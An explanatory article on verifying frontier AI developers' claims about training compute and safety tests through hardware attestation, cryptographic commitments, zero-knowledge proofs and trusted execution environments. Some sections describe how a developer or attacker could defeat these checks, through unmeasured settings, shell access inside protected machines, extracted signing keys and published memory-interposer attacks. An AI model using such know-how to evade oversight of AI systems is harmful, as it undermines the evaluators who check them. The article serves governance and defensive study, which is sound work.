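# Attestation and anonymous authorisation of frontier AI training runs and safety evaluations

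## What an evaluator needs to confirm, and the tools for doing so

Companies that train the largest AI models publish how much computing a training run used, what data went in, and how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities. Outsiders mostly have to take this information on trust, because the evidence behind it consists of trade secrets. Researchers in cryptography and computer security are working on ways for a company to prove particular statements about a run or a test while keeping the rest to itself. Part of this work concerns attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software and settings it loaded. Another part concerns anonymous authorisation, which shows, without identifying anyone, that somebody with permission started the job.

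In a hypothetical case, a developer declares that it trained a model with 3×10^25 arithmetic operations and that the finished model passed a safety test. Some laws use totals of this kind as thresholds for extra duties. On 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the run would last about 35 days at full speed, and longer in practice. An evaluator has to check both declarations without seeing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), the training data, or the names of the staff who started the run.

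### Six statements in one claim

The developer's claim contains at least six separate statements. Each can be false while the others are true.

| Statement | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | The declared code ran, but on software that imitates a chip, using a key stolen from a real one |
| The configuration (code, data, weights, settings, hardware) is the declared one | Genuine chips ran a permitted job, but on a different dataset from the one in the declaration |
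| The configuration meets the rules | The developer honestly declares training data that includes prohibited biological sequences |
| Whoever started the run had permission | An engineer whose permit had lapsed started a run that was otherwise in order |
| The evidence identifies no individual | Everything is in order, and the log that proves it contains the engineer's staff number |
| Nothing relevant went undeclared | Every declared run checks out, and a second cluster trained another model |

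*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) divides the checking of such declarations into accuracy, policy adherence and completeness. Accuracy covers genuine hardware and a matching configuration, and policy adherence covers the rules and the permission. Anonymity fits none of the three, because it limits what the evidence may contain rather than describing the run.

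*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reaches nearly the same division by considering how a party could cheat. The party could lie about a run, declare a forbidden run honestly and hope that nobody notices, use declared chips for undeclared work, or keep an undeclared cluster. Ruling out all four rules out any large violation. A cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the arrangement is roughly as good as its weakest check. A 99% chance of catching false declarations helps little if the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 20%.

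How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to show. Baker and colleagues note that narrower claims need fewer checks. An evaluator needs only accuracy to confirm that a model came from a particular run. Confirming that the developer trained nothing larger requires completeness, which is harder because the evaluator has to learn about computing that nobody has disclosed to it.

The claim also confuses three things that computer security keeps separate. Authentication establishes who somebody is, as when an engineer logs in with a password. Authorisation settles whether that person may do what they are asking to do. Attestation provides evidence about the machine and what ran on it. Most office systems authenticate people in order to authorise them, so people tend to treat the two as one step, but a system can authorise someone without knowing who they are. Gloria Z gives the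 example of an age check in which an outside identity checker vouches that a user is old enough, so neither the company running the service nor its auditor has to connect a name with what the user typed. The developer likewise wants its engineer to be able to show a valid permit without giving a name. A valid permit is not evidence of which program ran, because an authorised engineer can launch the wrong configuration. Evidence that the right configuration ran also doesn't show that an authorised person launched it, because a thief could have done so.

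### Where the idea came from

The language of claims and evidence goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers from thirty institutions, including OpenAI and Google Brain. By then AI companies had adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not the manufacturer's publicity. They asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They acknowledged that this is a looser standard than mathematical proof.

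Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, two of which are relevant here. One was that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, or at least agree on good practice for using existing secure hardware. The other was that a laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They also warned that being able to check claims would not by itself make developers behave responsibly, since some important claims cannot be checked and somebody still has to give developers a reason to behave well.

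### Who hides what from whom

The three main parties in the example are the developer, which trains the model; the evaluator, which checks the claim; and an issuer, such as a regulator, which grants permission for large runs. The chip maker and the data centre operator, which may also be the developer, are involved too.

The developer has the most to hide. A full declaration of how it used its chips would contain its weights and algorithms, which a rival could use immediately. Baker and colleagues consider a list of the developer's data centres much less sensitive, and observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The developer may also want to hide from the issuer which permit it used for which run. The issuer has to know whom it licenses, but it does not obviously need to track what each licence holder does afterwards.

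Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train on them, deliberately or not, and the score then means little. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that outside testing used to require either the evaluator to hand over its prompts or the developer to hand over its weights. Google DeepMind, their employer, tried to avoid both in August 2026 by letting outside evaluators test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model inside protected hardware. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had rehearsed the same arrangement in 2024 with public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,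 frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both.

One of the 2026 evaluators was AVERI, an auditing institute led since its launch in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 report. The pilot is the closest real counterpart to the safety test in the example, though it fell short of its design. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that some of Google's code could not be inspected, and that Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

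### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The US standards agency NIST calls such a function secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. The developer can therefore hash a weights file of several terabytes and hand over 64 characters. If anyone swaps the file later, the new file's hash will not match the original. In attestation, the hash of a component is called a measurement.

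Gloria Z warns that a loosely specified procedure for hashing a model can give two different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is unbroken. For example, if the procedure lists the weights in order but omits where each layer ends, a model with layers (1, 2) and (3) has the same hash as one with layers (1) and (2, 3).

A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a hash of 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash. A forger would need to factor 33 to work out the private key. That is easy, but real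 systems use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are infeasible to factor.

NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. A signature does not show that the information is true. Checking one also requires the right public key, because NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* has the verifier use the claimed signatory's key. The evaluator must therefore have some reason to believe that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. That reason ultimately rests on a root of trust, meaning the key on which every later signature depends and the party that made or certified it.

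A developer often wants to commit to a large collection of files and reveal only one of them. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing hashes. Say there are four data files. The developer hashes each one, giving h1 to h4, then hashes h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and hashes those two results together to get a single root, which it publishes. To show that the third file was in the collection, the developer hands over that file, h4, and the combined hash of the first pair. The evaluator recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. For a million files, 20 hashes are enough. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that work this way for the certificates that identify websites, so that anyone can audit the authorities that issue them. The proof shows that the file was in the collection, but not that the training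 run used it or that the other 999,999 files are harmless.

A published hash fixes data but does not always hide it. If the developer hashes the setting "learning rate 0.0003", the evaluator can hash a few hundred plausible learning rates and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer joins a long random string to the setting before hashing, and publishes the result, which is called a commitment. As long as the string stays secret, the evaluator cannot find the setting by guessing. When the developer later reveals the string and the setting, the evaluator recomputes the hash to check them. The developer cannot pass off 0.0001 as the original value without finding a second input with the same hash. If the developer in the running example commits to its weights before the evaluator sends any questions, it cannot substitute a better-behaved model for the test.

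### Proving without revealing

To use a commitment as evidence, the developer ordinarily has to open it, which reveals the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the evaluator that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In NIST's example, someone who claims that a number N is a valid RSA key can prove that N is the product of two suitable primes without revealing the primes.

A protocol that Claus Schnorr devised in 1989 shows that this is possible. In this small example, all results are remainders after division by 23. The developer has a secret number, 6. It calculates 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and publishes 18. It wants to prove that it knows the secret exponent that produces 18.

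1. The developer picks a random number, 5, keeps it secret, and sends 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The evaluator replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 4.
3. The developer computes 5 + 4×6 = 29. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 22 and sends 7.
4. The evaluator checks that 2^7 equals 9 × 18^4. Both leave 13.

The random 5 masks the secret 6. The evaluator could have produced a matching set of numbers alone, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working back to the opening number, so it learns nothing about the 6 from the exchange. But a developer that did not know the secret could have prepared for only one challenge in eleven, because it had to send its opening number before seeing the challenge. Real systems use so many possible challenges that a guess would almost certainly fail.

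In principle the statement can be far larger, such as "the weights behind this commitment produced this answer" or "I hold a valid permit". Proving that one holds a permit takes little computation, but proofs about large models take a lot. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving something about a model's answers has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than producing them. The gap has narrowed enough over the past two years that real-time proofs for the largest models look plausible in the coming years. Assurance about training was still a direction for future research.

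### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator, uses hardware to get a similar result with much less overhead. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and records measurements of what it loaded. It then signs these measurements with a key that the manufacturer has certified, which produces a signed record called an attestation.

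The standard illustration is the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. With a TEE, they agree on a short program that takes two numbers and outputs only the name of whoever entered the larger one. Each checks the attestation to confirm that only this program is running, then sends in an encrypted number. The safety test in the running example works the same way, with weights and test questions as the private inputs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also describes this arrangement, in which developer and evaluator run code they have both reviewed on inputs that neither shows the other. For the Gemini pilot, MINT Research gives a computing overhead of under 5%, a figure taken from measurements by NVIDIA, the chip maker.

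Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a TEE requires the evaluator to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and their handling of the keys. FAR.AI adds that present systems give limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the machine, and are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the confidentiality would hold against every state. Even a perfect TEE only runs the program it has loaded. Gloria Z points out that this program could leak the test questions by sending them to another server, without anyone breaking the encryption.

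## What a hardware attestation proves

In the running example, each of the developer's machines sends the evaluator a signed file of a few kilobytes. The evaluator never touches the machines, so it has to work out from these files whether the hardware is genuine and whether it loaded the declared software. RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, names the roles in this exchange. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against the manufacturer's certificates and a list of expected hashes. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to send its secret test questions.

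An evaluator can be both verifier and relying party, or it can have a service check the evidence. NVIDIA runs such a service for its GPUs, and Corvex (2026), a cloud company, uses one from Intel. A service saves work, but the evaluator must then trust its report that the evidence was valid. The Gemini pilot had this weakness because it relied on Google's own service.

### From power-on to acceptance

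An AI server contains at least one ordinary processor and usually several GPUs, and the evaluator needs evidence from both kinds of chip. Some Intel processors, for example, support Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the people who run the physical server.

When the virtual machine starts, TDX hashes its initial contents. Each piece of software then hashes the next one before handing over control: the firmware hashes the boot loader, and the boot loader hashes the core of the operating system, the kernel. Engineers call this measured boot. The results go into a few registers, which change only by a fixed rule:

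new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can add measurements to a register but cannot set it to a chosen value. If the developer boots a modified kernel, the boot loader records that kernel's hash in the register before the kernel runs. To hide this, the kernel would have to add a further measurement that brings the register to the value expected from the original kernel, and finding one would require breaking the hash function.

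Many machines also use secure boot, which blocks software without an approved signature. That alone would not satisfy the evaluator, because a vendor's signature on an old version with known security holes stays valid until the vendor revokes it. Measured boot shows which version loaded.

The evaluator now sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine combines this number with a public key it has just generated and requests a report containing both. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. A TDX module on the server produces the report, including the measurements, and a separate protected program signs it. Intel has certified the key used to certify the signing key, so the evaluator can follow the signatures back to Intel.

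The random number stops the developer from replaying an old report made before it changed the software. The public key stops the developer from forwarding the evaluator's request to a machine running the unchanged software, passing back that machine's report, and then reading the test questions on another machine. The evaluator can use the key in the report to encrypt its questions so that only the attested virtual machine can read them.

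The GPU has a chain of its own. For NVIDIA's chips it runs as follows:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private key into the chip, where neither software nor firmware can read it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. At power-on, the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It measures what it loads and derives a new key for signing reports. The fused key signs the public half of this new key.
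3. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, agrees on an encryption key with the GPU. Data can then cross the server's ordinary memory without the operator being able to read it.
4. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
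6. The verifier checks the signature on the report.
7. From the report, the verifier learns which driver and firmware versions the GPU has. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them one by one.

Programs run on the GPU only after this succeeds. Without the revocation check in step 5, a thief who extracted the key from a single chip could sign convincing reports indefinitely. The check helps only once NVIDIA has learned of the theft. The whole chain depends on Intel's and NVIDIA's keys. The GPU's certificate identifies the individual chip, though some attestation schemes can hide which chip signed.

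Attestation also lets the developer protect its weights. The developer can store them encrypted and have a key service release the decryption key only to a virtual machine with an approved measurement, so a copy of the files can't be decrypted on any other machine.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, while the processor's report covers the virtual machine, including any program in the measured image. Neither contains a hash of the training data or the weights unless software inside the virtual machine calculates one and adds it. On its own, an accepted attestation shows the evaluator that genuine chips in protected mode started a virtual machine with a specific hash, and that this virtual machine holds a specific key.

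### From one GPU to a training cluster

The developer's training run used 10,000 chips, but published accounts disagree about whether attestation can cover more than one chip at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. It states that confidential computing on GPUs (the industry's name for running jobs inside a TEE) does not yet support work on several GPUs at once, and concludes that TEEs suit small single-GPU checks better than full training runs.

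Ansari supports the point about several GPUs by citing an earlier report on FlexHEG, a proposed chip design, but NVIDIA's own documents contradict that point. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) had described eight-GPU modes for both Hopper and Blackwell chips the previous August. On Hopper, the older generation, this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The mode for Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic as well. Corvex announced in March 2026 that it was running the Blackwell version in production.

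| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), standard mode | 1 GPU | None | Available |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | Available |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Available, in commercial use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted | Announced January 2026; NVIDIA says the chips are in full production |

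The platform in the last row is a large step because it protects a whole rack of equipment as one system. VentureBeat describes it as the first to do this across processors, GPUs and the links between them. This also matters for safety tests, because eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little for the weights of the largest models.

A run on 10,000 chips would still need 1,250 servers of eight GPUs, or 139 of the new racks. If each server attests separately, the evaluator gets 1,250 valid reports but can't tell from them whether the servers worked on the same job, or whether another server joined in without sending a report. To fix this, every server would have to check the others' reports before exchanging data with them, and the group would have to record its membership somewhere the evaluator could see.

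Nertney and Gilson (2026), engineers at NVIDIA, gave a conference talk in June on attesting Vera Rubin racks, which included a solution for jobs that span several machines. One open problem they listed was how to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that an attacker cannot substitute a component or relay another component's report.

Moving data between servers is another difficulty. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that protected mode blocks this on the B200, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring the network card inside the protected boundary, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for the system tested.

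Ansari's statement about the hardware was therefore out of date when it appeared, but much of the conclusion still holds. NVIDIA documents protected groups of 8 and 72 GPUs, but nobody has publicly demonstrated an attested training run across thousands.

Many GPUs, particularly consumer cards, offer no attestation to the people who rent them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests a substitute that needs no help from the manufacturer. A program times how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory, and the resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. Those are different products, so the test does not show that the method can tell two cards of the same model apart. Such a fingerprint can help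 a customer notice that a provider has swapped the card, but it is not evidence of which software ran.

### What protection costs

If attestation slowed training a lot, developers would have a strong reason to refuse it. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with protection on and with it off, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover state can distort the result. An early, less careful run showed a 16% slowdown for a job whose real slowdown was 2%.

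| Job | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering queries, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Answering queries, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% in typical use |
| Answering queries, 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
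| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. On a single GPU, the slowdown comes from communication with the CPU. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work. One 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 submissions for each step of generating text, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally takes 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling submissions. In an artificial test, bundling a whole step cut the protected run from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal duration.

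The 34–39% loss in the table happened because protected mode made the GPU wait while the software copied each new piece of text back to the CPU. The patch moves that copying into the background.

Software cannot remove all of the slowdown when training uses several GPUs. Encrypting NVLink reduces its capacity by 10–18%, and training uses these links heavily. If the 13% figure held for the developer's 35-day run, protection would add about four and a half days; at 24%, it would add more than eight. These estimates are optimistic for a large cluster because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or the time for attestation and start-up.

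Other measurements fit the same explanation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1% to 7.5% for a large model on the B300, using software tuned for protected mode. Schambach and colleagues found overheads of 35% to 63% for a small model on a single H200. The overhead was largest when the GPU handled one request at a time, because the fixed delays were spread over less work. The Gemini pilot's figure of under 5% is therefore realistic for well-tuned software answering queries, but it should not be applied to training.

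GPUs have counters that record how many operations they perform, and Ansari discusses adapting them to check declared totals such as the 3×10^25 operations in the running example. However, NVIDIA turns its performance counters off in full protected mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A developer therefore cannot currently offer both full protection and counter readings.

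### What a valid report can miss

Even if every signature is correct and every hash matches, the developer could have run something other than what it declared, because a measurement covers only what somebody chose to measure.

Training programs take many of their instructions from outside their own code. A configuration file might give the location of the dataset, the number of training steps and the weights to start from. If the virtual machine reads this file from an ordinary disk after it has booted, the developer can point the same program at a different dataset and get the same report. The report proves even less if the measured program is a general tool such as the Python interpreter, because its hash is the same whatever script it runs.

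Small settings can also undermine an attestation. On Linux, the environment variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before its own code. If a virtual machine accepts such variables from the operator after measurement, and the operator can also supply a library, the operator can insert code of its choice without changing any hash. Trail of Bits, a security company, found gaps in what the attestation covered when it audited the system WhatsApp built to run AI features on private messages.

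The remedy is to have measured software hash each setting into a register before using it, or reject any setting not on a fixed list. For the training run, that would mean adding the configuration file, the root of the Merkle tree over the dataset, and the hash of the starting weights. The evaluator then needs an expected value for each. This is tedious, and an input is easy to overlook. A missing measurement does not cause an error, so the evaluator has to find the omission by studying how the system starts up.

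An attestation report can also become outdated. NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so in the running example the report would be 35 days old by the end of training. A fresh random number can prove that a second report is new, but the measurements in it may be as old as those in the first. The hash of the virtual machine's initial contents never changes after launch, and the other registers change only when software adds something to them. If somebody alters the program in memory on day 20, a report from day 21 can look identical to the one from day 1.

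Schambach and colleagues describe an everyday way for this to happen. Many data centres manage their machines with a program called Kubernetes, which lets administrators open a command line inside a running system, including a protected virtual machine, with a single command. The administrator then has full control inside the boundary that was meant to exclude the operator, and the attestation remains valid.

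ENCLAVEX adds a second layer of checks. A kernel component, itself measured at boot, hashes the AI application when it runs and signs the result. A key service then gives the decryption keys to the application rather than to the whole virtual machine, and only if the hash is on an approved list. The kernel also blocks the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. In the paper's speed tests, these protections added no measurable delay beyond that of the protected virtual machine. ENCLAVEX is not designed to stop attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

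A hash of the application does not show that it is free of flaws. NVIDIA states that its protected containers do not cover vulnerabilities in the programs they run. A bug in the code that reads training data could let a malicious file take control of the program without changing the hash. The developer could also leave such a bug on purpose, and the evaluator would find it only by reading the code.

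### Tracing a hash back to source code

People write and review source code, but machines run the binary files that a compiler makes from it. An attestation contains the hash of the binary. NVIDIA supplies the expected hashes for GPU firmware, but usually only the developer can supply the expected hash for its own training program. If the developer sends the evaluator source code and an expected hash, a matching hash in the attestation shows that the machine loaded the binary with that hash, but not that the binary was compiled from that source code.

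The evaluator can compile the source code and compare hashes, but with ordinary software the hashes often differ for harmless reasons. Compilers can insert the date or the names of folders on the programmer's computer, or include files in whatever order the disk returned them. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the program contains a back door.

A reproducible build lets anyone who starts from the same source code produce an identical binary. To make this possible, the developer fixes the compiler version, dates, file order and everything else that affects the output. The evaluator can then build the code it has read and compare the hash with the one in the attestation, without relying on the developer's word. The build has to be reproducible for the whole virtual machine image, including the operating system, libraries and drivers, because any of these could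 contain a back door. A compromised compiler would give the developer and the evaluator the same bad binary, which is a reason to review where the compiler came from.

Many developers will not hand over their training code. They could instead let the evaluator read it on their own premises. They could also compile it inside a TEE, which would attest that source code with a particular hash produced a binary with a particular hash. This keeps the code private, but someone the evaluator trusts still has to read it.

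Even with reproducible builds, a developer could prepare a special version for one occasion and hope that nobody compares it with the others. Transparency logs make this riskier. They store hashes of software in the same kind of Merkle tree that Laurie and colleagues describe for public logs of website certificates. The developer adds every version's hash to a log that it cannot delete from, and the evaluator rejects any attestation whose hash is not in the log. To run a doctored version, the developer would have to leave a permanent public record of it, and anyone could ask for the matching source code.

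Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for its phones. It publishes the hashes of its server software in a log, and a phone sends data only to servers that attest to a listed version. NVIDIA has announced that its confidential computing hardware, described above, will help expand the service on Google Cloud.

A log works only if everyone sees the same one. A dishonest log operator could show the evaluator a tree that includes the doctored version and show everyone else a tree without it. Independent parties can catch this by regularly comparing the roots they receive, since different trees have different roots. They also need to check the log's contents, because the hash of a harmful program can be added as easily as any other.

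## Who has to be trusted for an attestation to count

The evaluator in the running example now has a report with a valid signature and matching hashes. The signature proves only that somebody used a particular private key. To conclude that the report is true, the evaluator has to accept four more things:

1. The private key exists only inside a genuine chip.
2. The vendor certifies only keys of that kind.
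3. The firmware records what the machine really loaded.
4. Whoever holds the machine cannot extract the key.

If any of these is false, the developer may be able to send a false report that passes every check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a recent standard with this limit, published by OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. Under the standard, a customer's server gets the decryption key for a model only after attesting, but the signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key. The standard's 91 public test cases use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU, so passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works.

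### The vendor's keys

The evaluator cannot inspect the factory where the vendor put the key into the chip, so it has to assume that no copy survived. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of a TEE to accept. Anyone who has a copy of a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, can sign reports containing any measurements they like without owning a chip. A dishonest employee with access to the vendor's certifying key could certify a key stored on a laptop, and the evaluator would see an ordinary chain of certificates.

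The other checks on a GPU are not independent of NVIDIA, because they also rely on services that it runs. An evaluator can do the comparison on its own computer, but it is still comparing NVIDIA's signatures with NVIDIA's lists. A dishonest vendor could abuse this dependence, but none of the published attacks described below needed one. They exploited flaws in design or firmware.

### Firmware that reports on itself

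Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the firmware reports correctly. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a proprietary system with so few detailed specifications that security researchers struggle to analyse it.

SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX, relies on a small security processor to set up memory protection and sign attestation reports. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host could leave part of the protection switched off while the system reported a successful start. The host could then read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack needed no physical access and worked every time.

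AMD issued firmware updates, but the researchers had told the company about the flaw in August 2025, eight months before it became public. An evaluator who accepted a report from an AMD server in December 2025 had no way to know that a host could forge it. Evidence about a training run may be needed for years, so the evaluator should record the firmware versions and expect to reopen old cases.

A vendor can also change a protection without telling anyone. In April 2026 Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux hobbyist, noticed that his AMD desktop computer no longer encrypted its memory, although the setup menu still showed the feature as on. Jacobs reports in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs* that the motherboard maker MSI traced the change to a firmware update from AMD. The case involved consumer chips and a feature separate from attestation.

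### Getting at the key

Processors keep most of their data in separate memory modules, so a TEE has to encrypt that data to protect it from anyone who taps the connection. Since 2025 several research groups have shown that a device placed between the processor and the memory can defeat this protection. Others have found weaknesses that attackers can exploit without such a device. The table includes SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

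| Finding | Guarantee that failed | Products affected | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Secrecy of protected memory; with Battering RAM, also its integrity | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Out of scope; a stronger mode on newer chips helps against Battering RAM |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secrecy of memory, including signing keys | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPU attestation | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
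| SNPeek | Secrecy, through side effects of computation | AMD SEV-SNP | Known and out of scope; AMD pointed to newer features |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Isolation of memory, truth of reports | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware updates |
| Flaw in AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Integrity of the firmware | AMD EPYC servers, several generations | Out of scope, but AMD issued fixes |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Freshness: the processor could accept old data as current | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope; no simple software fix |

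TEE.fail matters most for attestation because it recovered signing keys from processors with up-to-date protection. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the equipment for such an attack at under $1,000. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also affected NVIDIA's scheme, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machine to attest the GPU. The attackers therefore didn't need to extract a key from the GPU.

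In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). For attacks that tamper with memory, such as Battering RAM, Intel recommends an extra integrity check available on its newer Xeons. The TEE.fail attack only reads memory, and it works on those newer Xeons.

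The DDRop attack was even cheaper, using a device that costs under $200 according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. An attacker who already controls the server's software can install the device during a brief visit. The researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations on Intel's TDX, but the effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

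Side-channel attacks infer secrets from things such as timing or patterns of memory use, and some need only software. In the running example, the developer runs the server used for the safety test, so it could use such an attack to learn something about the evaluator's questions. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a toolkit that measures these leaks, and classes everything the toolkit demonstrated as behaviour that AMD had already documented and excluded. Side channels can also threaten the attestation itself. Gloria Z cites Plundervolt, which leaked keys from Intel processors by changing their voltage to cause errors, though Intel was able to patch it.

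### Built for customers of a cloud

The vendors treat physical attacks as out of scope, which is reasonable for the product they sell. A company that rents a server from Google wants protection from other customers, hackers and rogue administrators. It does not expect Google to attach probes to the memory. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that the customer has a contract and can go to court. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation than it could gain.

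None of this carries over to a developer that owns its data centre, because the party under suspicion then controls the building. Under a treaty, the suspect may be a state, which also controls the guards and the courts. Commercial designs also give up some physical protection for speed. For example, NVIDIA left out encryption between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. That is a sensible choice in a guarded building unless the guards work for the suspect.

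An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second root of trust to fix this. A security chip on the server, certified by the cloud provider, signs its own record of the software that started, and the protocol ties this record to the processor's report so that the two must come from the same machine. They built a version on Google Cloud. Intel has proposed a simpler scheme, in which the provider signs a statement that a machine belongs to its fleet.

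Either scheme would help an evaluator if the developer rented its 10,000 chips from a provider that the evaluator trusts. If the developer owns the data centre, the second signature comes from the party being evaluated. Both schemes also reveal who runs the machine, which an anonymous scheme may be meant to hide.

Even with genuine hardware in a trusted building, the evaluator could be connected to the wrong machine. In the running example, the report contains a public key to prevent this. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to tie a report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists WhatsApp's private AI service among the systems affected. A public key in the report may therefore not be enough to protect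 the evaluator's test questions.

### A careless company, a cheat and a state

How much this matters depends on the developer. A careless company isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it forgets updates, ignores revocation notices, or runs a program that checks a signature without comparing the hashes. Gloria Z expects these lapses to be common, because each check adds friction and a company gains little from resisting extreme attackers. Attestation works well against such lapses, because outdated firmware shows up in the report and an evaluator that does its own checking will catch it.

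A company that cheats has physical access to its own servers for as long as it likes. Ansari expects commercial actors to attack mostly through software, and treats physical attacks as realistic only for better-resourced groups. That looks too optimistic, because the equipment for a physical attack costs $200 to $1,000, and a developer that can buy 10,000 AI chips can also afford the equipment and someone to operate it.

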